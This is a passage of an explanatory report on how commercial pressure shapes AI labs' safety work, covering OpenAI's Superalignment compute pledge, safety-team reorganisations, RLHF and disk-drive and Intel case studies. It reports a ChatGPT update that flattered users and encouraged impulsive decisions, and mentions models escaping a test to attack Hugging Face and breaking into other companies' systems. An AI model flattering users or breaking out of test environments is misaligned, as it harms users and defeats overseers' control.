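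Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and agreed that the company had to keep improving its safety work. Kahn noted that their plan emphasized testing models under development much more than theories about controlling future ones.

A New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published the first figure for the team's real share in April 2026. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Researchers believed that OpenAI was saving the better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike also told the reporters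 that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool", meaning it helped persuade worried researchers to stay.

Most of these sources are anonymous, and the two groups may overlap. People who leave a company in a dispute are also likely to remember its worst side. But Leike spoke under his own name, and although one source in Kahn's article disagreed with the others about when the shortage began, all of them said that the team received nothing close to 20%.

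### What 20% would have amounted to

The pledge covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Many people took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which would have been much more because the company's fleet was about to grow enormously.

The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table shows the safety work's share of the whole fleet at the start of each year under each schedule, assuming that the fleet triples every year and that the delayed schedule provides 1% in each of the first three years.

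| Year of the pledge | Size of fleet (July 2023 = 1) | If 20% of the 2023 stock each year | If 5% each year | If 1% for three years, then 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 9 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 27 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Spread evenly, the pledge would have given safety researchers 5% of the 2023 stock of computing power each year. If the whole fleet tripled each year, their share of it would have fallen below 1% after about eighteen months. Even under the most generous version of the pledge, it would have fallen below 1% by the fourth year. Epoch AI's estimate supports the tripling assumption for 2026, but it measures spending rather than chips, and growth in earlier years may have been faster or slower.

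The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% is a share of OpenAI's compute at the time, so it can't be compared directly with the promised 20%. Superalignment lasted about ten months. If OpenAI's fleet was tripling yearly, an even schedule would have given the team 5% of it at the beginning and about 2% at the end. The reported share was below that for nearly the whole period. It fits the delayed schedule, in which most of the compute would have arrived in the fourth year, but OpenAI dissolved the team long before then.

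In answer to questions from US senators in 2024, OpenAI wrote that its earlier commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company", rather than to one team, and that it was still honouring it. Altman posted the same thing.

The original announcement partly supports this. In it, OpenAI offered the compute for work on a research problem, called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" on that problem, and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. It is hard to see how ordinary product safety could count towards a promise about systems much smarter than people. Whatever other teams received, the team OpenAI had created to work on the problem was asking for chips and not getting them.

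The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise on the broad reading, using little of its current computing power. If that power has tripled each year, a fifth of a year's work by the 2023 chips now equals about 0.7% of OpenAI's annual capacity. The company may already have used several times that much on safety. The researchers who wanted the compute in 2023 and 2024, when providing it would have been a real sacrifice, had left or moved to other work.

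### Why measurable work tends to win

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has more than one task, some of which the employer can't measure well. The employer pays for measured results. The employee decides how much effort to give each task by comparing the pay it brings with the time and strain it takes.

The key condition in their model is that the tasks compete, so that more effort on one makes extra effort on the other more costly. Formally, the cross-derivative ∂²*C*/∂*t*₁∂*t*₂ is positive, where *C* is the employee's cost of effort and *t*₁ and *t*₂ are the efforts on the two tasks. A stronger reward for the measurable task then draws effort away from the other, even if the employee cares about both.

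In a simplified version with invented numbers, an engineer gives *p* units of effort to product work and *s* units to safety work, and the total burden of that effort is ½*p*² + ½*s*² + *kps*. The number *k* sets how strongly the tasks compete. Each unit of product work brings a reward of *a*, such as a bonus or a better chance of promotion. Each unit of safety work brings a reward of *b*, which is mostly the engineer's own satisfaction, because nobody can measure the result. The engineer does best when *p* + *ks* = *a* and *s* + *kp* = *b*.

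Let *k* be 0.5 and both rewards be 30. The engineer then gives each task 20 units of effort. Suppose a product succeeds and the company raises the reward for product work to 45. Product effort doubles to 40 and safety effort halves to 10, though the engineer cares about safety as much as before. If *k* were zero, product effort would rise from 30 to 45 and safety effort would stay at 30.

Holmström and Milgrom advise the employer to weaken the reward for product work if safety matters and nobody can measure it. In this example, if the engineer doesn't mind risk, the best reward for product work is *B*₁ − *kB*₂, where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are what one more unit of product work and of safety work are worth to the company. If safety work is worth twice as much as product work, the best reward is zero.

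Labs have many measures for their products, including revenue, weekly users and release dates, but few for safety research. The two kinds of work compete for compute almost automatically once every chip is busy, because time spent on one job is unavailable to the others. They also compete for staff whose weeks are already full. They may not compete when one piece of work serves both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, can make it more useful and also less likely to do something its users did not want.

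In the model, the employer loses when the unmeasured task goes undone. The problem is probably worse for AI, because if a frontier AI system causes a disaster, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Even a perfectly designed bonus scheme would then give safety less weight than the public might want.

Safety research was the Superalignment team's whole job, so its members did not have to divide their effort between competing tasks. Holmström and Milgrom also recommend this arrangement, in which work that is hard to measure and work that is easy to measure go to different people. But the team's chips came from a common pool, controlled by executives who were also responsible for products. Kahn's sources described what those executives refused but not how the company rewarded them, so the model is only a plausible explanation of the refusals.

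### Safety teams after Superalignment

OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its broader research arm so that they would not be "cloistered", as Holmes paraphrases it in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Versions of this argument have accompanied later changes.

People continued to leave that summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune in August 2024 that only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as a person in every area). He did not think the departures were coordinated and described people as "individually giving up". These figures are one former employee's count and depend on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety.

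In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, telling colleagues that the same mission would be easier to pursue from outside the company. OpenAI started a team called Mission Alignment at about that time. It disbanded the team sixteen months later, in February 2026, and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

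The largest change of reporting line came in July 2026, when Chen told staff that OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports Chen's explanation to Wired that he wanted safety work to be part of developing frontier models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

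A dispute followed over the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web, whose article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) was based on the Financial Times report. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree on whether the new arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. Separate leaders now handle cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, and OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

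Chen's argument is strong. A safety team that sees a model only just before launch can ask for small repairs or try to stop the release, which is difficult by then. People who work beside the engineers can object while the model is still easy to change. Superalignment's history also suggests that a separate team is of little use if others control its chips.

Critics answer that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. The multitask model makes this worry more precise. Glaese is now responsible for both research progress, which is comparatively easy to see, and safety, which is not. Holmström and Milgrom advised employers to avoid this combination. However, their model does not cover the benefit Chen hoped for, because it does not deal with how early people learn about a problem.

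OpenAI's behaviour in the following weeks counts somewhat in Chen's favour. In July its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure computing environments first. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the chips running Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments to test safety and security improvements. This shows that OpenAI can prioritise safety work, but in this case it did so after a public accident, and it is unclear whether the new reporting lines made any difference.

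The closures are weaker evidence of drift than the refused requests for compute. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed around the time their leaders left, and a company may reasonably reorganise a team that has lost its leader. Turnover was high everywhere in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of safety and ethics and the chief futurist among a larger group of departing executives, and one of its sources said the company was overdue in clearing out underperformers. The repeated changes probably did disrupt the continuity of safety work. Research on controlling future AI systems can take years, and a researcher who joined Superalignment in July 2023 had a different manager within a year.

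### What outsiders can find out

A lab's total computing power is the easiest thing to estimate. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Estimates for Google and Meta are harder because their AI labs share chips with cloud customers and the rest of the company, and it isn't clear that the labs use even half of them.

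Published estimates give a rough picture of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put the cost of running models for users at $1.8 billion. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development, according to an estimate that Epoch AI later summarised. Only about a tenth of that went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development work. These figures suggest that customers were using perhaps a quarter of OpenAI's compute two years after ChatGPT's launch. Research as a whole apparently still had most of it, so it is harder to blame customers alone for the small share that Superalignment received. Much of the competition may have come from other researchers, who were building the models that OpenAI would sell next.

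None of these estimates separates out safety, and doing so would require a definition that everyone accepted. Some experiments test both a model's performance and its safety. Of two labs with the same projects, one could report a large safety budget by counting all its work on making models follow instructions, while the other could report a tiny one by counting only research on future systems.

OpenAI's newer disclosures have a similar gap. In August 2026 it said that monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running of trained models) being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say how much of its total compute is monitored inference. If the share were a tenth, monitoring would take about 2% of the total, and if it were half, monitoring would take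 10%. Unlike the compute promised in the Superalignment pledge, the compute used for monitoring should grow as the monitored work grows.

In November 2026 OpenAI began what it calls embedded assessments, in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These outside organisations may learn which safety projects are short of chips, but the work OpenAI has described does not include auditing its compute budget.

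For now, the best information about how a lab divides its compute comes from people who have fallen out with it. All the detailed accounts of refused requests for compute are about OpenAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind may treat their safety researchers better, or fewer of those researchers may have quit and spoken to reporters.

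## Which safety work grows and which shrinks after a product succeeds

Another line of safety research had become part of ChatGPT before the Superalignment team asked for chips. The chatbot learned to hold a useful conversation through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) reports that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, citing a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Christiano's co-authors included Jan Leike, later a leader of Superalignment, and Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic.

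A language model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with more questions. Nobody can write an exact rule for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers, and engineers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, a program that scores any answer. In the usual version, the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the scores. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

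This procedure can teach a model both to refuse to explain how to build a weapon and to write a better cover letter. Delaney and colleagues think its largest benefit to a company is that it makes the model more useful. It also makes a chatbot less likely to offend people, which protects the company's reputation.

Once ChatGPT had millions of users, safety work on human feedback also improved the product. A lab's total spending on safety is therefore a poor guide to its priorities, because such work can raise the total while the lab neglects the problems that most worried its founders.

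### Work with and without a present customer

Product safety protects or improves something customers already use. It includes teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, catching accounts that use it for fraud, making it reliable and keeping children safe. Long-range safety deals with systems a lab has not built yet, or with faults no customer has noticed. It includes scalable oversight, which means developing ways for people to check an AI's work when they can't fully understand it. Researchers also test for hidden goals, in case a model behaves well under observation but would act differently if it expected to get away with it.

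A manager who divides chips by expected revenue can put a rough value on product safety. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Lawyers can estimate the value of avoiding another such case. A child-safety feature can also have a launch date, and product managers have their own reasons to sponsor it.

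Tests for hidden goals have none of these advantages. If a test finds nothing, the model may have no hidden goals, or the test may have missed them. The company may have to delay a model that customers are waiting for if the test does find something.

Delaney and colleagues expected labs to favour techniques they could use soon over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AIs criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. They also saw a conflict in research on power-seeking, the tendency of a system to gather resources or control to reach its goals. A company that sells an AI to run a supply chain wants it to plan far ahead and persist, but those traits are close to the ones that worry researchers, so a remedy might make the product less valuable.

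Long-range safety work can become commercially useful, though, because selling agents gives a lab a practical reason to study how to supervise them. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling AI systems that their developers do not trust. But by 2026 OpenAI was using one of its strongest reasoning models to watch the coding agents its own staff used, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

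### What the labs publish

To find out what labs were working on, Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, then assigned each paper to the topic that fitted best. The table lists the five largest topics (power-seeking ties with research on honest AI) and what the researchers think a company gains from each.

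| Topic | Papers | Likely gain to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | More helpful chatbots and fewer offensive answers |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 19 | Easier hiring, and perhaps better models later |
| Robustness (behaving well in unusual situations) | 10 | Products that customers can use for riskier work |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Evidence to show regulators and the public |
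| Power-seeking | 3 | Little, and possibly less capable agents |

The commercial explanation fits human feedback well, but it doesn't explain why interpretability came second, since few customers would notice progress in it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain its interest. A lab's founders can apparently keep some research going without much commercial demand for it.

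A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), complicates the argument further. It used an AI model to help sort 1,178 safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025, 383 of them from five companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and the rest from six American universities. Over time, the companies focused more on alignment and on testing models before release, and less on problems in deployed products, such as bias. Only about 4% of their generative AI papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted six company papers on behavioural topics such as flattery and persuasion, and none covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

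This finding seems to conflict with the idea that selling products draws safety teams towards present customers. Part of the explanation is that Strauss and colleagues count human feedback as alignment, so some of the growth they found may be product development. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about harm to their customers. A lab that finds its chatbot is hurting people can change it without publishing a paper that a lawyer could use in court.

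The AI Safety Index gives the most recent yearly counts. Its publisher, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, extended a list started by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman. The list covers technical work that could plausibly help prevent extreme risks and leaves out papers on capabilities or hallucinations.

| Year | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
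| 2023 | 7 | 2 | 13 |
| 2024 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| 2026, to 31 May | 8 | 5 | 7 |

Anthropic's count nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, while Google DeepMind's fell by about a third. At the pace of early 2026, the full-year totals would be about 19 for Anthropic, 12 for OpenAI and 17 for Google DeepMind. The numbers are small, and the institute's staff took over the list partway through 2025, so a change of one or two papers means little. But long-range safety research did not disappear from these labs as their products grew.

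Safety's share of the labs' work is much harder to establish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had an AI model classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Readers of a second posting of the study objected that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, which could account for the fall. One added that labs publish hardly any of the research that makes their best models more capable. If so, safety's share of publications may be a poor measure of how a lab's researchers spend their time.

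### The update that flattered

A lab's raters can follow written guidelines about accuracy and harm, while customers click on what they like. After ChatGPT's success, OpenAI had hundreds of millions of customers. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reports that ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained on their choices. This training helped make GPT-4o, the default model from May 2024, very popular. Early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people loved them on LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

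In April 2025 engineers began using ratings from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons as another source of reward. A small change in the weight of customers' ratings can change a model a lot. In an example with invented numbers, a model starts out flattering users in half of its answers. Customers prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, which by the earlier formula gives it a lead of about 0.4 in their score. In the experts' score it is 0.3 behind. Training rewards a weighted average of the two scores, and *d* is flattery's lead in that average.

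In the standard mathematics of this training, the odds of a flattering answer end up at e^(*d*/*β*), where *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. If *β* is 0.1, raising the share of customers' ratings in the reward from 20% to 60% raises *d* from −0.16 to 0.12, and the model goes from flattering people about 17% of the time to about 77%.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a similar explanation: several changes together had probably weakened the company's main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". (Sycophancy means a model telling people what they want to hear.) The new model also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

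The Journal's sources said that colleagues had warned earlier that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in The New York Times. They reported that the company tried several candidate versions on a sample of users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

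OpenAI gave a slightly different account. It said that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal review. Either way, managers had to weigh encouraging user figures against colleagues' impressions, without a launch test for sycophancy that might have settled the matter. They released HH and later called that decision "the wrong call".

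OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising terrible ideas. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

The restored version was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

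OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a release over bad behaviour even when users' ratings looked good. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and said this use would become a more important part of its safety work.

### Usage targets and users in distress

OpenAI had not always watched its user numbers so closely. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023. The hire was controversial because researchers were used to judging a release by how impressive it was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

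Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

It is hard to know how much of this harm ChatGPT caused. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but with so many users, many would be ill anyway. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used the chatbot most. Loneliness may be both a cause and a result of heavy use, but the finding should still worry a company that treats frequent use as a sign of success.

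Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company wants to help users thrive and that it looks at whether they return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". People also return to chatbots that flatter them, and counting daily users does not distinguish between the two reasons.

The company's safety work on the problem grew quickly. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered people less and challenged delusional thinking. Nina Vasan, whose Stanford laboratory tested the model with psychiatrists, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns in long conversations. OpenAI also began searching for discussions of suicide and offered alerts to parents. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, it said that simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance had become standard tests before a launch.

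Pressure to increase usage returned soon afterwards. In October 2025 Turley told all employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal, also reported by Platformer, of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman's "code red" memo followed in December, just over seven months after the rollback. Its first priority was to improve the model's performance through "better use of user signals". The Journal reported that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the method, and a spokeswoman said that the company balanced users' feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Pressure also came from users, some of whom later revolted when OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement (Fortune, 2026).

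By the time of the memo, OpenAI had tests for flattery and knew far more about the harm, and the memo does not show that it repeated April's mistake. But its safety staff now had to find a version of ChatGPT that would protect vulnerable people without putting off too many other users.

### What a successful product gives back to safety

Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Altman testified in May 2026 that becoming a for-profit company was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. The argument has merit, because research on the most capable models requires access to them, they cost billions of dollars, and a lab that refuses to sell anything may have no frontier model to study.

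At first, sales did not directly cover these costs. Epoch AI cites projections that Anthropic would take in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spend about $9.7 billion, so investors had to provide much of the money. By the first half of 2026, the company's revenue exceeded its spending on computing and staff combined, which makes it much more plausible that products can pay for research.

More revenue doesn't necessarily produce more safety research. Anthropic's revenue had grown about fourteenfold in a year, but it published eight extreme-risk papers in the first five months of 2026, almost exactly its average pace in 2025. Papers are a crude measure, since one may take ten times the work of another and some results stay private. Hiring changed faster. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the share of Anthropic's job openings in sales and related work rose from 17% to 31% in a year.

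Some money also reaches researchers outside the labs. Google DeepMind distributes between $5 million and $15 million a year through a safety research fund, according to the Future of Life Institute, and OpenAI gave $7.5 million to an alignment fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI's gift is less than 1/6,000 of its estimated compute commitments for 2026. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation could make a much larger difference, since it has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year of March 2026, partly in what it calls AI resilience. It has that much money because OpenAI's business succeeded.

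Wide use also exposes faults that labs miss. In April 2025, the public showed OpenAI within two days that its tests had failed to catch sycophancy. But researchers could have found it earlier, since Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's staff had debated emotional dependence in 2020, when a companion app called Replika was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Users are also unlikely to report a fault that pleases them or to notice one that a model conceals.

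Business customers give labs a different incentive. A bank or hospital will not rely on a model that behaves unpredictably, so Delaney and colleagues expect robustness research to be essential to selling AI for serious work. This demand probably makes products safer, but it does not extend to models that customers never use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged running models without some of their public safeguards during the internal tests in which those models broke into other companies' systems. Labs have a sensible reason to turn off refusals in such a test, because a model that refuses to hack will not reveal how well it can, but that reason does not apply to monitoring, which Anthropic also left off.

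Anthropic makes the broadest argument for commercial success. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which one company shows that carefully developed models can sell and rivals then compete on safety. A lab whose models nobody wanted would be unlikely to start such a race. Finke mentions critics who consider some of OpenAI's safety work derivative of Anthropic's, and if they are right, the strategy is having some effect. The two companies now also jointly mentor young safety researchers on subjects including scalable oversight and the control of untrusted models.

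Some of Anthropic's former allies think its success is making the danger worse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Their fear is about future systems, so current evidence cannot show whether they are right. Good practice can apparently spread slowly between competitors, though, since OpenAI still had no launch test for sycophancy three years after Anthropic developed one.

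## How customers, investors, suppliers and staff hold a lab to its product

ChatGPT's users changed how OpenAI trained its model just by choosing the answers they liked. Other groups have a more direct hold on a lab, because it can't operate without what they provide. Cloud companies supply its chips, investors supply its money, and its best researchers could leave for a rival at short notice. In their 1978 theory of resource dependence, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that an organisation has to keep satisfying whoever controls the resources it needs, which gives those people influence over what it does, whatever its formal chain of command.

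### Disk drives and existing customers

The theory does not explain how customers' wishes determine which projects a company's managers support. Christensen and Bower (1996), in *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms*, explained this by combining the theory with Bower's account of how projects win sponsors. They studied hard disk drive makers, whose industry changed so quickly that the same kind of transition could be observed several times.

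In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) describes collecting the specifications of every disk drive introduced worldwide between 1975 and 1994, which let him see who had led each change in technology. Established firms led every change that gave their existing customers more of what they already wanted, even when it was very hard to make. IBM and its rivals each spent more than $100 million developing one new kind of recording head. These findings contradicted Christensen's initial idea that leading firms failed because they could not keep up. But the same firms fell behind on smaller drives, which were easy to build from standard parts but held less data.

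| Change in disk size | How many established makers followed |
|---|---|
| 14 to 8 inches | A third, about two years behind the newcomers |
| 8 to 5.25 inches | Half by 1985, and the other half never |
| 5.25 to 3.5 inches | 35% by 1988 |

Seagate, which made 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, had working 3.5-inch prototypes by early 1985. Its marketing staff showed them to IBM and other existing customers, who wanted 40 or 60 megabytes. The prototypes held 20 and cost more per megabyte. The programme manager lowered his sales forecast, and the executives cancelled the project because the same engineers could bring in more revenue by improving the larger drives. Christensen thinks the executives read their own market very accurately. By the time Seagate began selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988, the industry had shipped nearly $750 million worth, many of them for portable computers that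 Seagate's customers did not make.

Christensen and Bower also interviewed managers at the leading firms. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, engineers at established companies had often built the first prototypes of the new drives. The companies therefore had the ideas and skills. But the projects lacked a powerful customer, so middle managers had little reason to stake their reputations on them.

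The study is better at explaining why good firms missed these opportunities than at showing what they should have done. Of the 129 companies that entered the industry after 1976, 109 failed, so ignoring the biggest customers was also risky.

Long-range safety research resembles Seagate's small drive in that few customers are asking for it. But customers who wanted small drives could buy them from newcomers, and the established firms lost business. If a lab neglects research on future systems, it may lose no business, and other people may suffer the harm. Seagate could also enter the market three years late and still sell drives, but a lab that waits until customers demand tests for hidden goals may not have the years that the research takes.

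### Intel and the personal computer

Intel's customers gained power over it partly because it had beaten its competitors. Burgelman (2002), in *Strategy as Vector and the Inertia of Co-evolutionary Lock-in*, traced Intel's lock-in to the success of the single, tightly focused strategy that Grove pursued as chief executive from 1987 to 1998. Intel and the personal computer market developed together until Intel found it hard to do anything else.

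*Entre dirigisme et décentralisation* (Burgelman and Boisivon, 2006), the record of a talk Burgelman gave in Paris, explains how each success made Intel more dependent on computer makers. They had insisted on a second supplier, so Intel had to share its technology with competitors such as AMD. Its 386 processor was far enough ahead that Intel could stop sharing and become the only supplier. But every new generation of processors needed a factory costing around $2 billion, and Intel could recover the money only if a few computer makers bought the chips.

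IBM and Compaq did not want the Pentium at first, so Intel spent about $500 million advertising directly to the public with its "Intel Inside" campaign. It also began making the other chips on a computer's main circuit board, so that smaller companies such as Gateway could build Pentium computers if the large ones refused. Both moves gave Intel more power over its customers and put more of its money into the same market. Burgelman told his audience that a company that dominates a market also becomes dependent on it.

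Burgelman's 2002 study compared four attempts to develop new businesses at Intel and found that lock-in had made the company slow to change. In Paris he described two ventures from the period. Intel spent hundreds of millions of dollars on ProShare, videoconferencing software that hardly anyone wanted. Its networking business did somewhat better, but its manager, Frank Gill, could not persuade Grove to back it fully. A few years later, Gill's successor told Grove that fast chips are of little use unless data can reach them quickly. Grove agreed that Intel could not let another company control the connections that carried the data.

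Gill's successor won the argument by presenting networking as something the processor business needed. A safety researcher at an AI lab can likewise argue that the lab's products need work on supervising agents, but can hardly argue this for research on systems the lab may not sell for years.

Intel could still act quickly on some things despite lock-in. When computers at half the usual price threatened its sales, it produced a cheaper processor, the Celeron, within six months of Grove telling his managers that they had a phobia of cheap products. OpenAI was similarly quick to withdraw its flattering update once users complained. A locked-in company can respond very fast to trouble with its main product, which makes its slowness elsewhere easy to miss.

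### Amoral drift

Lock-in mattered to Intel because it could reduce the company's future profits. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales asked what happens to a company that has a social purpose as well as a profit motive. They described an "amoral drift", in which market pressure tends to make public companies give up social commitments even if their shareholders are not selfish.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes how shareholders decide whether to sell to a buyer who would run the company more profitably by doing something harmful. Each shareholder considers the price, the harm and the chance that their own decision will settle the outcome. A person with one share among millions feels hardly any responsibility, so they sell.

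Suppose a million people each own one share worth $100, and a bidder who plans to dump the company's waste in a river offers $110. Each shareholder would pay $1,000 to keep the river clean, so any of them would refuse the offer if the decision were theirs alone. But a shareholder who sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome weighs a $10 gain against an expected loss of 10 cents, a ten-thousandth of $1,000. They all sell, for a total gain of $10 million, though together they would have paid $1 billion to stop the dumping.

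Directors can foresee a takeover by a bidder with a profitable but harmful plan, so they may adopt the plan first to keep control. Many also believe that the law requires them to maximise shareholders' returns, which can lead them to adopt such a plan even without a bidder. Hart and Zingales's remedies, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders, include a commitment in the company's charter, shares with unequal votes, and a board like that of a charitable foundation.

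*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. As private companies, they had few ordinary shareholders to fear, but they had given large financial claims to their employees and cloud suppliers, whom the chapter calls superstakeholders. Shareholders who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but researchers can leave with their skills, and a cloud company can withhold chips.

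Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay what scarce engineers can demand, so the labs had good reason to offer them part of future profits. These deals also change which risks the engineers prefer. Someone on a fixed salary gains little if the company triples in value and may lose their job if it fails, so they have reason to prefer caution, while someone with valuable shares gains a great deal if a gamble succeeds.

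One possible remedy is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals, usually over about three years. But someone would have to measure safety, and the worst dangers might not appear until long after the shares had been paid out. A lab could also borrow money that it need not repay if it keeps its social promises, and use the cash to pay people who would otherwise want shares. Finding enough lenders who care about those promises would be difficult. Anthropic now has enough revenue to pay more in cash, though its employees might still prefer shares.

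### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, on 17 November 2023. The directors said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. As directors of a nonprofit, they had no shareholders to answer to and no duty to make a profit, and nobody seriously disputed that they had the authority to fire him.

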